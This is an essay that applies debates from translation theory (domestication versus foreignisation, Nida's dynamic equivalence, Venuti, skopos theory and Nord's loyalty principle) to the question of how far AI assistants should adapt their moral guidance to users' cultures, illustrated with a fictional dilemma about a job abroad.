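# Adapting AI Models' Values to Different Cultures: What Translation Theory Can and Cannot Teach

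## What is being adapted when a model is fitted to a culture?

Cultural adaptation of an AI model means changing how it answers to suit the society of the person asking. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Companies offer them to the public as assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. One model usually serves people in many countries, and many of them ask it personal questions. Its developers must decide whether it should give everyone the same moral and social guidance or vary that guidance by culture. Translators have faced a similar choice for two thousand years, and software, game and film companies face it whenever they sell a product abroad.

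The word "adapt" can cover many things, as a fictional case shows. A woman has a job offer abroad, but her parents expect her to stay near them, and she asks an assistant whether she should go. Researchers have put very similar questions to real models. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas on which cultures divide, including a career that conflicts with parents' wishes and an eldest child's move abroad. Each ends "What should I do?" and is worded so that neither option looks obviously correct. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* uses a similar question, whether to take a new job, as an example of one with no universal right answer. The company accepts that any answer Claude gives to it will reflect certain values.

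The assistant can infer the woman's culture only from the language of her message and what she says about herself. Jeripity Venkata varied these two clues, sometimes changing the language of a question and sometimes adding a sentence such as "I am from India". Such clues could change an answer in at least four ways, some of which hardly anyone would object to.

### Manners, knowledge, facts and moral weight

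Language and manners are the most visible layer. The reply could be in Korean instead of English, address the woman formally or as a friend, and refer to her parents as a polite stranger would. *CultureConverse* (2026), a framework for testing assistants on everyday problems in East and Southeast Asia, has a category for choosing the right title, honorific, kinship term or level of formality, and for recovering after using the wrong one. Such a mistake may offend her, but correcting it need not change the advice.

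Background knowledge is what the answer assumes about her life. A well-informed adviser would have some idea of who usually looks after ageing parents where she lives, whether an eldest daughter has duties that a younger one does not, and how neighbours might talk about a family whose child has left. Without that knowledge, an adviser might recommend a care home in a town that has none. But someone can know a great deal about values without holding them. For example, an anthropologist may accurately describe an eldest daughter's duties and feel bound by none of them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) similarly distinguishes values from factual cultural knowledge because values provide principles for evaluating, justifying and guiding behaviour.

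The answer also presents facts, such as the salary, the visa terms, the cost of flights home, and how people in her position have fared. Some of these should differ between countries, because visa rules and family law do. The worry is that an assistant might vary the others too. It could tell one woman mostly about promotion prospects and another mostly about the loneliness of parents whose children emigrate, and every sentence in both replies could be true. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement of how the company adapts its products to different countries, rules this out for consumer products such as ChatGPT. A local version may use a different language or tone, but it may not change the "substance or balance of facts". "Balance" covers which facts are selected as well as whether they are true.

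The last layer is moral weight, meaning how much her parents' expectation counts against her own wish to go. Weight is easily confused with the verdict. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, uses career dilemmas that separate the two. In one, a senior employee in corporate finance, who supports a partner and two children, is offered an art residency in another city. Accepting means quitting at once, losing a bonus and risking the family's insurance. The study defends each option on grounds of self-direction and, separately, on grounds of security. The obvious argument for the residency is that a life should reflect one's own choices, but the study also defends it on grounds of security, because the family depends on a future that the parent can sustain in body and mind. The argument for staying can rest on security, because of income and tuition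 fees, or on self-direction, as a refusal to let someone else's timetable dictate one's path.

The same thing can happen in the case of the woman with the job offer. An assistant might advise her to go because the life is hers, or because a foreign salary would pay for her parents' care. The recommendation is the same, but only the second reason gives weight to her parents' interests. The assistant can also favor one concern before it recommends anything. If it begins by asking what she wants, or how her parents would manage, it already gives that concern a little more weight.

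The nearest published division comes from *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022), a survey of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It names linguistic form and style, common ground (what people already know in common and rely on when they talk), "aboutness" (which information people care to pass on) and values. The match is close, but the layer of facts in the job-abroad case also includes whether the reply is accurate, which "aboutness" does not cover.

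The layers also overlap. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* gives the example of Japanese, whose levels of formality reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society, so choosing a verb form can express a view about who owes respect to whom. Knowledge and weight are just as hard to separate in practice. *CultureConverse* has a category for managing filial obligation, which covers financial support, living arrangements, career choices influenced by family needs, and balancing personal goals against obligations. An assistant needs local knowledge to help with any of this, but no amount of it determines where the balance should lie.

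This is also where the published rules are least definite. OpenAI wants its systems to be locally relevant, which includes "reflecting cultural norms and values". It then limits localisation by allowing changes to language and tone but not to the facts. The weight of a daughter's duty to her parents is neither a matter of tone nor an ordinary fact, so the rule does not make clear whether a model may change that weight to suit a culture.

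### How a model comes to have expressed values

The argument about adapting a model's values does not assume that the model has an inner life. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system's values as normative considerations that its responses state or demonstrate. These expressed values can be observed in the response, whatever produces them. For example, a model states a value when it tells the woman "this is your decision", and demonstrates one without naming it when it works out how often she could afford to fly home.

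Several stages of a model's development shape these values. Developers first train a network to predict how a text continues, using a very large body of text. Novels, advice columns, religious commentary and forum arguments all contain views about what children owe their parents, and the model's later answers draw on them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude's reasoning to use human concepts by default because of this training on human writing.

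A model at that stage can continue any kind of text but has no settled way of answering a question. It gets one from post-training, the further training that shapes its behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes training the company's models further on conversations in which the model plays one participant, the assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare alternative answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. If most of them prefer the reply that urges the woman to follow her own plans, replies of that kind become more likely for everyone. Anthropic also trains its models for character, and its researchers note that the approach differs slightly for each Claude model.

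A behaviour specification, a public document on how a developer's models should behave, sets out the aim of the training. The two main examples here are *Claude's Constitution* and the *Model Spec*. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution with Claude as its primary reader and give it a crucial role in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as mainly for human readers, though the company also trains its models towards it and tests them against it. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents intend.

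A specification can bear on the woman's question without mentioning families. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and also to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. Most readers will agree with both, but families and societies differ on whether a move abroad lies within a daughter's own purview or partly within her parents'. Greater capability would not remove this difficulty because, as OpenAI points out, intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

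Finally, people give a model instructions when they use it. OpenAI ranks these by authority:

- Root rules come from the *Model Spec* itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- System rules come from OpenAI too, but can vary with the product or with characteristics of the user such as age.
- Developer instructions come from a business that builds on the model, such as a careers service that wants short, practical answers.
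- User instructions come from the person asking. The woman could request advice that takes her parents' wishes as fixed.
- Guidelines are defaults that give way to context, even when nobody asks for a change.

The guidelines are the most relevant to culture. OpenAI allows contextual cues, background knowledge and a user's history to override them, so one might suppose that the language of a message could too. Anthropic also lets businesses and users adjust defaults. Askell and colleagues add that instructions supply context that changes which action is best, but don't change the norms for judging it. This distinction matters to anyone who wants to adapt a model without changing its principles.

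They also suggest imagining a thousand different people sending the same message. Seen this way, a model's way of responding is closer to a policy than to an individual choice. A human adviser who misjudges the woman's family makes a mistake about one family, but a developer who decides how much weight the model gives to parents decides it for all thousand women, some of whom want permission to leave while others want help explaining to an employer why they will stay.

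None of these stages is culturally neutral. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points to two sources of bias. Developers train mainly on English-language text from the internet, which reflects the assumptions and social norms of the people who wrote it, and the people who rate answers in post-training bring their own cultural backgrounds to the ratings. The specifications may be a third source, since two companies in San Francisco wrote them in English.

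How much each source contributes is uncertain. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that models' apparent Western tilt comes from the make-up of their training data, arguing that models built for Arabic or Chinese do not show the pattern this explanation predicts. It attributes more of the tilt to the survey method others used to detect it. Anthropic has measured differences in the values Claude expresses across languages but does not yet know which properties of its training data produce them.

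The case for calling the starting point non-neutral does not depend on that dispute, though. Any reply to the woman gives her parents' wishes some weight, even if that weight is zero. If a developer chooses not to adapt the model, its answer still uses whatever weight training happened to produce.

### The terms that come from translation

Translation rewrites a text in another language for people who could not otherwise read it. The original is the source text, and the culture of the new readers is the target culture. Localisation is broader. W3C's *Localization vs. Internationalization*, a short guide from the body that sets standards for the web, defines it as adapting a product, application or document to the language, culture and other requirements of a particular market, or "locale". Much of the work is routine, such as changing date formats, currency, keyboards, sorting order, icons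 and colours. It also covers legal requirements and references that might give offence. W3C adds that a product may need a thorough rethink where the accepted way of learning differs, for instance in whether it centres on the individual or the group. Such a rethink goes well beyond changing currency symbols and is fairly close to the case of the woman and her parents.

AI developers have borrowed part of this vocabulary. OpenAI uses "localization" to describe its work with governments, including a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. Few published works take the comparison with translation much further than the word. Applying translators' older debates to the choices of AI developers is mostly an argument by analogy, and each step needs testing.

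The analogy is worth testing because translators and developers both have to decide how far to go towards their audience. A translator who meets a proverb with no equivalent can replace it with a local one or leave it strange. A developer can have the assistant answer the woman much as a respected relative might, or in a way that lets her see that the advice comes from outside. Changing the language of the reply raises little of this difficulty, so the analogy has to be tested on how the assistant weighs moral considerations. A translator has a source text to be faithful to, but it is not obvious what a developer should be faithful to when the woman asks whether she should leave home. Two candidates are the behaviour specification and the answer that the model would have given in English.

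## Why have translators disagreed about adapting a text to its readers?

Translators disagree about how far a text should change to suit its readers. Domestication means translating a text to fit its new readers' norms, so that it reads as if written for them. Foreignisation means translating it so that readers can still tell it comes from another culture. The terms are recent, but the disagreement goes back to ancient Rome. Much of it arises because each side has usually had a particular kind of text and a particular pair of languages in mind.

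### The case for translating the sense

In 46 BC, Cicero wrote *De optimo genere oratorum* to introduce his Latin translations of two speeches that the Athenian orators Aeschines and Demosthenes had delivered against each other. He explained that he had translated them as an orator would, keeping the themes and the shapes of the sentences but choosing words that suited Roman conventions. He thought he owed the reader the words by weight rather than by number. He was writing for students who wanted a model of Athenian style, and a speech in stilted Latin would have been a poor model.

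More than four centuries later Jerome, best known for his Latin Bible, quoted Cicero to defend himself in *To Pammachius on the Best Method of Translating*. A friend who knew no Greek had asked him for a private Latin version of a letter in which one bishop rebuked another. Someone took the translation from the friend's desk, and Jerome's enemies accused him of falsifying the original. Among other things, he had written "dear friend" where the Greek had "honourable sir", and had left out a title of respect. Jerome called these trifles. They belong to the layer of manners, but the complaint had more merit than he allowed, because the form of address in a letter of rebuke shows how much respect the writer still has for the man he is correcting.

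Jerome answered that he had not changed the sense or added any doctrine. When he translated from Greek, he said, he rendered "sense for sense and not word for word". He offered the letter's opening line as a test. A literal version would warn the clergy against being "carried away by the estimation of the clergy", which is barely intelligible. Jerome had written "we ought not to misuse our position as ministers to gratify our pride". His critics replied that the Greek word meant "judgement", not "pride", and that he had added the misuse of a position. Jerome's version reads much better, but a translator who renders the sense must first decide what the sense is, and a reader without Greek cannot check that decision.

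Jerome made one exception, for Scripture, "where even the order of the words is a mystery". But later in the same letter he lists places where the evangelists and apostles quoted the Hebrew Bible loosely, and he concludes that in Scripture too the sense matters more than the words. Still, many later translators accepted the idea behind the exception, that a translator has less freedom where the wording itself carries authority.

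### Nida and the handshake

The best-known modern argument for adaptation came from Bible translation, the field that Jerome had tried to exempt. In *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964; main passages reproduced with a critical commentary by Bible Research), Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators around the world, distinguished two aims. Formal equivalence means matching the form and content of the original as closely as possible, while dynamic equivalence aims to affect the translation's readers as the original affected its own. A translation achieves dynamic equivalence if someone at home in both languages and cultures could say, "That is just the way we would say it."

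Nida's example comes from Paul's letter to the Romans, in which Paul tells his readers to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal translation would keep the kiss and probably add a footnote saying that this was a customary greeting at the time. J. B. Phillips, an English clergyman whose New Testament Nida admired, instead wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around". The kiss was an ordinary greeting for Paul's readers, but many English readers in the 1950s would have found it startling, so keeping the act would have changed its effect. The handshake keeps the greeting ordinary, but it drops the word "holy", and Phillips's readers don't learn from it that early Christians greeted one another with a kiss.

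Nida thought translators could not naturalise everything. Pharisees, the Lamb of God and Solomon's temple had to stay because, in his view, they are too deeply embedded in the message. He also noted that people in parts of West Africa clear the path before a chief, so they would take the branches thrown before Jesus on the road into Jerusalem as an insult. He recommended a footnote there, reasoning that everyone knows other peoples behave differently.

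Adaptation also depends on knowing the new readers well, and Nida himself made a mistake about them. He wrote that the Jívaro of Ecuador would not understand Paul's remark that long hair disgraces a man, because Jívaro men wore their hair long and the women cut theirs short. Bible Research cites people who had visited or studied the Jívaro and reported that both sexes wore their hair long.

A deeper difficulty is knowing what effect the translator is supposed to reproduce. The Victorian poet and critic Matthew Arnold pointed out that nobody can know how the *Iliad* affected its first hearers. He advised translators of Homer to ask scholars with a feeling for poetry whether the English moved them as the Greek did. Nida had quoted Arnold in support of his own view, but Bible Research traced the quotation to a secondary source and found that Arnold had rejected the idea it expressed. It also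 argues that the other writers Nida cited as supporters wanted an equivalent effect only in style, and never expected a translation to remove the reader's need for historical background.

Arnold's problem is less severe when both audiences are alive, because a researcher can question them. An AI developer could compare how people in two countries react to an assistant's advice, but would still have to choose which effect to keep constant. The English reply might make its reader feel free to leave home and supported by a friend. An equivalent reply to the woman with the job offer might make her feel just as free, or it might make her feel just as well supported, but by her family.

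Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and scholar, later used the handshake to attack Nida's whole principle. Translationista's *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011), a blog post that recalls his lecture, concedes that the rendering is dated and reminiscent of 1960s Connecticut, but objects that one bad example does not refute a principle. The objection is fair, but Venuti's fuller case does not depend on the handshake. Most of that case grew out of a German lecture of 1813.

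### The case for keeping a text foreign

Friedrich Schleiermacher, a Protestant theologian who had translated Plato, gave the lecture *On the Different Methods of Translating* to the academy in Berlin. He said that a translator has only two routes. The translator can leave the writer in peace and move the reader towards the writer, or leave the reader in peace and move the writer towards the reader. He warned that if a translator mixed the two, the writer and reader would probably not meet at all.

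He preferred to move the reader because people form their concepts in the language they grow up with, and original writers reshape that language in turn. It therefore makes no sense to ask how the Roman historian Tacitus would have expressed his thoughts as a German, because a Tacitus brought up in German would have had different thoughts. So the aim of making an author write like a native is empty as well as difficult. A translator can realistically offer the experience of a person who reads the foreign language with ease and pleasure but never stops noticing that it is foreign.

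Schleiermacher also considered something very close to dynamic equivalence, a century and a half before Nida, and refused to call it translation. He called it imitation, a work meant to be for its readers what the original was for its own. To get the same reaction, he said, "one sacrifices the identity of the work". His clearest example was comedy, which depends on the manners of its time. A translator who wants the playwright to sound German must cut or replace whatever Germans do not do. The audience then keeps shifting between two worlds and cannot tell the author's wit from the translator's.

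Schleiermacher admitted that his method requires the translator to write stiffer German than he could and to put up with the pity of experts. He also admitted that it works only where the public already wants foreign books and the language is flexible. Where readers have little experience of foreign works, he thought free imitations and paraphrases should come first, to awaken a taste for them. So even he made the choice of method depend partly on the reader.

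The French translator Antoine Berman gave critics a way to check translations against this preference. In a 1985 essay he described twelve "deforming tendencies" by which translators of literary prose alter a text, often without meaning to. For example, clarification spells out what the author left obscure, and ennoblement makes plain or clumsy prose elegant. Berman also objected to replacing a foreign proverb with a local one of similar meaning, because the reader loses the original image. By his standard, Jerome's opening line deforms the text because it is clearer than the Greek.

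Venuti added an argument about power. His *Genealogies of Translation Theory* (1991) starts from the observation that publishers, reviewers, readers and translators judge a translation successful when it reads so fluently that it doesn't seem like a translation. He developed the point in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995). According to Myskja's *Foreignisation and resistance* (2013), Venuti drew his evidence from reviews of translated books published between 1947 and 2005, in which reviewers repeatedly praised current, standard English and criticized archaism, slang and mixtures of British and American usage.

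Venuti objected to fluent translation partly because of how it treats the foreign culture. Every translation replaces the original, but a thoroughly domesticated one also removes the signs that the author lived by other norms. He was equally concerned about the effect on the translator's own culture. A translator who wants to sound natural will use the language of the dominant group and avoid that of marginal ones, so the foreign book ends up reinforcing views that the majority already holds. Fluency also affects the individual reader, who has no reason to question the translation because it looks like the original rather than one person's interpretation.

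Venuti therefore recommended dialect, archaism and other non-standard forms that interrupt the reader. He admitted that these do not show readers the foreign text directly, because the translator constructs the foreignness from materials in the reader's own language. In later work he continued to attack what he called "an illusion of immediate access to the source text", as quoted in World Literature Today's review of his book *Contra Instrumentalism*.

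His argument about the individual reader applies to AI models better than the rest. An assistant that writes faultless, friendly Korean sounds like a well-informed Korean. The woman can't tell from the sentence whether the weight it gives to her parents came from Korean writing, from American raters or from a rule in a behaviour specification, and she is less likely to ask when the Korean is better.

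### What the critics found wrong

Maria Tymoczko, a translation scholar who shared Venuti's political aims, doubted that anyone could act on his advice. Myskja reports her complaint that Venuti never established what makes a translation foreignising or how much foreignness is enough. He seemed to treat translations as either foreignising or not, though this is surely a matter of degree. A critic could instead define a foreignising translation as one that produces cultural resistance, but Myskja points out that this would make the claim that foreignisation creates resistance circular.

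The English translation of Freud shows how hard the labels are to apply. Freud used an everyday German word, *Fehlleistungen*, for slips of the tongue and similar lapses. His English translators chose "parapraxis", which seems foreignising because most readers have to look it up. But the psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim argued that such choices made Freud sound scientific enough for British and American doctors. If he was right, the translators had adapted Freud to the norms of the readers who mattered most, even though the word was strange to others. In practice, translators also mix the strategies. The South African linguist Haidee Kruger compared 21 translated children's books with their originals in *The translation of children's literature in the South African educational context* and found blends that varied with the type of book, its origin and the languages involved. The translators'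 stated opinions did not always match what they did.

In *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*, Pym (1995) objected that Schleiermacher's choice between the foreign author and the home reader leaves out people who belong to both cultures. Schleiermacher used *Blendlinge*, an unkind word for children of mixed descent, as an image of what a translator might produce. Pym replied that mixed communities have done much of the world's translating. His example is twelfth-century Toledo, where the translators included Jews, converts from Judaism, Italians and Mozarabs, who were Christians with an Arabic-speaking background. The woman with the job offer may likewise have studied in English and may argue with her parents in another language. An assistant that asks only which culture she belongs to misdescribes her by assuming that she has just one.

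Pym also had practical doubts. He pointed out that Venuti offered no figures to show that difficult translations change a society, and that the harder a translation is to read, the fewer people it is likely to influence. He noted that European film-makers complain when American distributors subtitle their films instead of dubbing them, because subtitles, though they keep the foreign voice, mark the film as something for an elite. In a review of Venuti's next book, Pym remarked that Venuti had argued for non-standard language in standard academic English. Freeth (2024), in *Beyond the Translator's Invisibility*, repeats another of Pym's complaints, that the "Anglophone" world in Venuti's history seems to consist only of Britain and the United States.

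Tarek Shamma's objection is the most damaging because it concerns what foreignising translation has done to the people it was meant to respect. Shamma studied nineteenth-century English translations of Arabic literature, including Richard Burton's *Arabian Nights* of 1885. Burton wrote a strange, archaic English that stayed close to Arabic turns of phrase, and he added many notes on customs, many of them sexual. Shamma argued that Victorian readers already expected Arabs to be exotic, sensual and cruel, and that Burton's odd prose seemed to confirm this, when on Venuti's description it should have unsettled them. A foreignising translation therefore challenges readers only if it is strange in ways they don't expect.

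The choice of text can have the same effect. Myskja imagines a graphic sermon on hell, translated from a conservative religious culture for secular readers. The sermon will feel foreign however the translator words it, and if such sermons are marginal in that culture, choosing one makes the whole culture look more alien than it is.

### How the direction of power changes the choice

Venuti was thinking mainly of translation into English, whose readers rarely have to adjust to anyone. Foreignisation makes these more powerful readers adjust, which is a large part of why it seems respectful. When a text is translated from English into a smaller language, foreignisation makes the less powerful readers adjust instead. The Irish scholar Michael Cronin, whose argument Myskja also discusses, held that foreignisation suits minority languages badly when a major language already threatens them. Speakers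 of such a language meet English words and habits all day. A translator who carries more of them over adds to the pressure, while one who translates fluently shows that the same thing can be said in the smaller language's own way.

Neither method has always served the same political aims. Jerome described domestication as a victory when he praised a predecessor for leading the meaning of his originals captive into his own language "like a conqueror". Schleiermacher spoke while Napoleon dominated much of Europe, and he preferred foreignness partly because he rejected the French taste for elegant adaptations. Though this sounds like resistance by the weaker side, he ended by hoping that German would gather the treasures of world literature at the heart of Europe. Pym adds that Hitler later prohibited domesticating translation, in rather similar terms.

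South African children's publishing is a current example of this imbalance. Kruger found that publishers relied on translation much more for books in African languages than for books in Afrikaans or English, and produced correspondingly less original work in African languages. Translators from different language groups disagreed about whether to domesticate, which is hardly surprising given how differently their languages rely on translation.

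If a model's values lean towards those of English-speaking societies, an assistant that weighs moral considerations the same way everywhere resembles someone translating from English rather than into it. Venuti's case for foreignness is then much weaker, because the people who must adjust have less influence over the model. On Cronin's reasoning, adapting to them would be more respectful.

However, Venuti's worry about dominant groups still applies when the direction is reversed. A translator who aims to sound natural adopts the majority's language, and an assistant that aims to sound local will probably adopt the majority's values. In the job-abroad case, those may well be the values of the parents' generation, but the daughter who wants to leave and the friends who left before her also belong to the culture. Myskja finds Venuti's ideas most valuable for conflicts like this within the receiving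 culture, though he doubts that anyone can reliably identify foreignisation or predict its effect.

### Keeping the foreign element and explaining it

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed a way of translating that avoids some of these objections. In his 1993 essay "Thick Translation", he discussed translating proverbs from Twi, a language of Ghana. The words of a proverb may be easy to translate, but they leave an outsider with no idea what a speaker would use it to do, such as warn a nephew or settle a dispute. Appiah suggested surrounding the translation with notes and glosses that place the proverb in its language and culture. He had in mind teachers who want their students to understand why people elsewhere think and act as they do.

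Nida's literal "holy kiss" with a footnote is a small example of the method. But Nida used notes only where a natural translation wasn't possible, or for students with a special interest in the original, while for Appiah explanation was a main purpose of translating. The translation keeps the foreign practice and the notes explain why it was ordinary to the people who followed it, so readers have to guess less than Schleiermacher's do.

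Notes do not guarantee respect, though, as the hundreds in Burton's *Arabian Nights* show. Much depends on whether a note explains people's reasons or displays their oddities. The translator also still decides which customs need explaining. And while a student will read a page of commentary on one proverb, someone reading for pleasure may skip it.

### What happens when people read foreign elements

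Most of these arguments rest on claims about readers that nobody had checked with them. In *A Cognitive Perspective on Equivalent Effect*, Walker notes that researchers have rarely used eye tracking to study how people read translations, and names Kruger's work as an exception. In *Child and adult readers' processing of foreign elements* (2013), Kruger tested Afrikaans-speaking children and adults. She prepared domesticated and foreignised versions of pages from two picturebooks translated from English. An eye tracker recorded how long readers looked at the altered words, how often their eyes stopped there, how long the first stop lasted and how often they glanced back. Longer and more frequent looks usually indicate more mental effort. She then checked comprehension with short questionnaires or interviews.

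Kruger found that foreign elements affected both effort and comprehension, but the effects varied from one element to another and between children and adults. The results therefore support neither publishers who fear that any foreign word will be too hard for a child nor theorists who think that foreignness adds no difficulty.

A later experiment suggests why the results vary. Li, Lyu and Hu (2026), in *Child and adult readers' processing of foreignized elements*, tracked the eye movements of children and adults as they read translated Chinese picture books. Foreignised words consistently affected the first stage of reading, but whether they caused difficulty later depended mostly on their context. Children relied on the pictures more than adults did, especially when the text was complicated. The children said they preferred foreignisation when the text was fairly easy, while the adults preferred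 domestication however easy it was. Adults choose most of the books that children read, and they may be more cautious about foreignisation than the children are.

*Cross-cultural engagement through translated news* (Scammell and Bielsa, 2022) examined whether foreignness in a translation helps people take an interest in another society. Focus groups responded to Reuters reports about France, some in the usual style, which replaces French particulars with terms familiar in English, and some in experimental versions that exposed those particulars. There were indications that the foreignised reports helped readers engage with the French context. However, the study was exploratory, and people in a focus group pay closer attention than someone glancing at headlines.

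Nobody in these studies was asking for advice. Someone reading about another country can enjoy an unfamiliar word, but a person making a decision may have less patience for it. The finding most likely to apply to advice is that readers tolerate less foreignness when the rest of the text is demanding, as advice about a family conflict already is.

### Three answers to the job-abroad question

The translators' options are easier to compare when written out as an assistant's replies. Suppose the woman writes in the language of a country where most people expect an eldest daughter to stay near her parents. Suppose also that the assistant's usual answer in English, which serves here as the source text, starts from her own wishes. The three replies below are invented, and each would come with the same facts about salary, visas and flights.

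A domesticated reply might read:

> Your parents have counted on having you near, so I'd talk to them before answering the company, and bring an aunt or uncle they trust. You could ask how they would manage if one of them fell ill, and whether your brother could do more. If they are uneasy, you could ask the employer about a one-year contract, since a year abroad with their blessing will be easier on all of you than five years without it.

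She could act on this reply tonight. It takes her family's expectations for granted, as a relative would, and offers proposals she can repeat to her parents without embarrassment. But the assistant has put her parents' wishes first without telling her, and she may mistake that for good sense. If she wrote to the assistant because everyone around her already talks like this, she has gained nothing. The reply also depends on a guess about her based on her language, which could be as wrong as Nida's guess about Jívaro hair.

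A foreignised reply might read:

> I usually start from what you want, and I'll do that here, although my answer may sound blunt to your family. You are an adult and this is your decision. I think you should take the job if you would regret refusing it. Your parents' disappointment matters, but it is not enough reason to stay. An adviser who grew up near you might well put this differently.

Here she can see that the advice comes from a particular place, and she can discount it. She also hears a view that perhaps nobody at home is willing to voice. Without the reply's first and last sentences, the same advice in perfect local prose would hide its origin, which was Venuti's objection to fluent translation. But the reply doesn't help her with the hard part, which is working out how to say any of this to her parents. If the model's values do come mainly from richer and more powerful societies,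 the reply also leaves the adjusting to her, as we would expect from Cronin's argument.

A thick reply might read:

> A lot of advice written in English treats a job abroad as the adult child's own choice, because it assumes the parents will have other support. Many families near you treat it as a shared choice, because a daughter close by is both practical help and a sign of gratitude. If you see it as your own choice, the main question is whether you would regret refusing. If you see it as shared, the main question is who would look after your parents and whether they could come to agree. Families in your country disagree about this too. Which view is closer to yours? I can help you weigh the offer or plan the conversation.

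This reply shows her both starting points with the reasons behind them, and it is still useful if the assistant has misjudged her background. It has less of the domesticated reply's false familiarity and gives her more to work with than the foreignised one. But it is the longest of the three and recommends nothing, which may frustrate someone who asked what she should do. The assistant has also chosen which two views to describe, and in what order. With a phrase like "many families near you", a careless version could sound like Burton, explaining her own parents to her as if they were a curiosity. The assistant could shorten the reply by giving one recommendation first and putting the explanation after it, like a footnote, but she might stop reading before she reached it.

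## Whom should a translator serve when author, client and reader disagree?

The older debate about translation was mostly about the writer and the reader. A working translator usually also has a client, such as a publisher, hospital or manufacturer, who pays for the translation and has a purpose for it. The client states that purpose and the intended readers in what translators call a translation brief. Once there is a brief, the translator no longer decides alone whether the text should read as familiar or foreign.

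### Letting the purpose decide

Hans Vermeer, a German linguist, argued in lectures at the University of Mainz in 1976 and 1977 that a translation's purpose should determine how the translator works. He called this purpose the *skopos*, Greek for "aim", and his approach became known as skopos theory. *A tale of two Skopos theories* describes a very similar earlier model that developed in the Soviet Union before the Second World War, until the purges of the 1930s disrupted it. Vermeer set out his full theory in a 1984 book with Katharina Reiß, who had worked on how different types of text need different kinds of translation. The book was published in English as *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (2014).

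Vermeer reasoned that translating is an action and that people act to achieve something, so achieving a translation's purpose matters more than following a particular procedure. The book's formula for this is Trl. = f(sk), meaning that a translation is a function of its skopos, or purpose. A second formula, Sk = f(R), makes the skopos depend on the recipients, because nobody can tell whether a purpose makes sense for readers they know nothing about. The source text matters less than in older theories. Vermeer treats it as an "offer of information", and the translator uses the skopos to decide which parts of the offer matter.

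For example, a translator who wants the opening of Genesis to work as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words, even if some of their meaning is lost. One who wants a beautiful text should follow the new readers' standards of beauty, and one who wants to inform should put the meaning first. Reiß and Vermeer also discuss a German death notice. A translator who wants to show English readers what such notices are like should keep all the elaborate wording, but one who wants to tell people in Britain that a man has died should write the kind of notice they are used to.

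On this view, there is no general answer to whether Phillips was right to replace the holy kiss with a handshake. A historian of the early church needs the kiss, but members of a congregation who want to know how to treat one another may do better with the handshake. Vermeer also did not think a translation had to have the same effect as its original. He compared the *Iliad* in Homer's day to a television soap, and doubted that any adult would read it that way now.

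Skopos theory also changes the choice among the three replies to the woman with the job offer. The foreignised reply suits her if she wants to know how an outsider would see her situation, but if she has to face her parents this evening, the domesticated one is more useful. Both purposes are hers, though, and in skopos theory the client often sets the purpose.

### The objection that any purpose will do

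Vermeer accepted that under his rule the end justifies the means. He added that the end must be reasonable, but he judged reasonableness by the norms of the person's culture and situation, which gives little protection when those norms are at fault. He also counted a translation as provisionally successful as long as nobody protests, but readers who cannot see the original often don't know they have anything to protest about.

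Pym complained that the theory produced "mercenary experts" who would fight for any purpose able to pay them (quoted in Nord, 2007, *Function plus Loyalty*). A Croatian edition of *Astérix*, a French comic that made fun of France, illustrates his concern. Serbia and Croatia shared one version while Yugoslavia existed, but after Croatia declared independence, a new Croatian version was published with a great deal of publicity. *Astérix, vom Gallier zum Tschetnikjäger* (Kadric and Kaindl, 1997) documents many places where this version changed cultural details and added allusions that could turn readers against Serbs.

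If the client wanted to stir up feeling against Serbs, the skopos rule alone gives no reason to call this a bad translation. Kadric and Kaindl concluded that the theory is dangerous without ethical principles to guide it, though they granted that translators often aren't responsible for what their clients choose. The case is uncomfortable for anyone who sees cultural adaptation as a form of respect, because fitting the translation closely to its readers made it useful as propaganda.

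### Loyalty to people instead of texts

Christiane Nord, a former student of Reiß and Vermeer, kept the skopos rule but limited it in 1989 with a principle of loyalty, the translator's responsibility to the author, the client and the readers. She distinguished loyalty from fidelity, which is a likeness between two texts. A translator can be faithful to every word and still mislead the reader about what the author wanted.

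The author, client and reader may expect incompatible things, so loyalty cannot mean doing what each of them expects. Nord asks translators to foresee such conflicts and explain any departure from what people expect. The translator's duty to readers is mainly not to deceive them. In *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*, Nord says that a translator who breaks the usual conventions must tell readers what has changed and why. The translator also has a duty to the author not to turn the author's intentions into their opposite.

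Nord tested the principle on a German New Testament she produced in 1999 with her husband, the biblical scholar Klaus Berger. Paul and other New Testament writers condemn *porneia*, a Greek term for prostitution, adultery, incest or marriage with a heathen, depending on the passage. Most German Bibles translate it as *Unzucht*, an old legal word for forbidden sexual practices. Nord argued that German readers take this to mean things they would never do, so they feel pleased with themselves when the text is meant to make them change their lives. She and Berger used modern expressions instead, such as "sex scandal" for a case of incest at Corinth. A reviewer called the modernisation completely idiotic. Nord replied that the preface had explained the method in detail, and that once translators have stated their purpose, critics can only judge whether they achieved it.

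This reply is too strong. A preface lets readers know what they are getting, but it doesn't make the translation's purpose acceptable. If the Croatian *Astérix* had stated its aims honestly in a preface, it would have deceived fewer people but still encouraged contempt for Serbs. Nord's rule about the author's intentions would probably exclude the translation even with that preface, so her principle is stronger than this defence of it.

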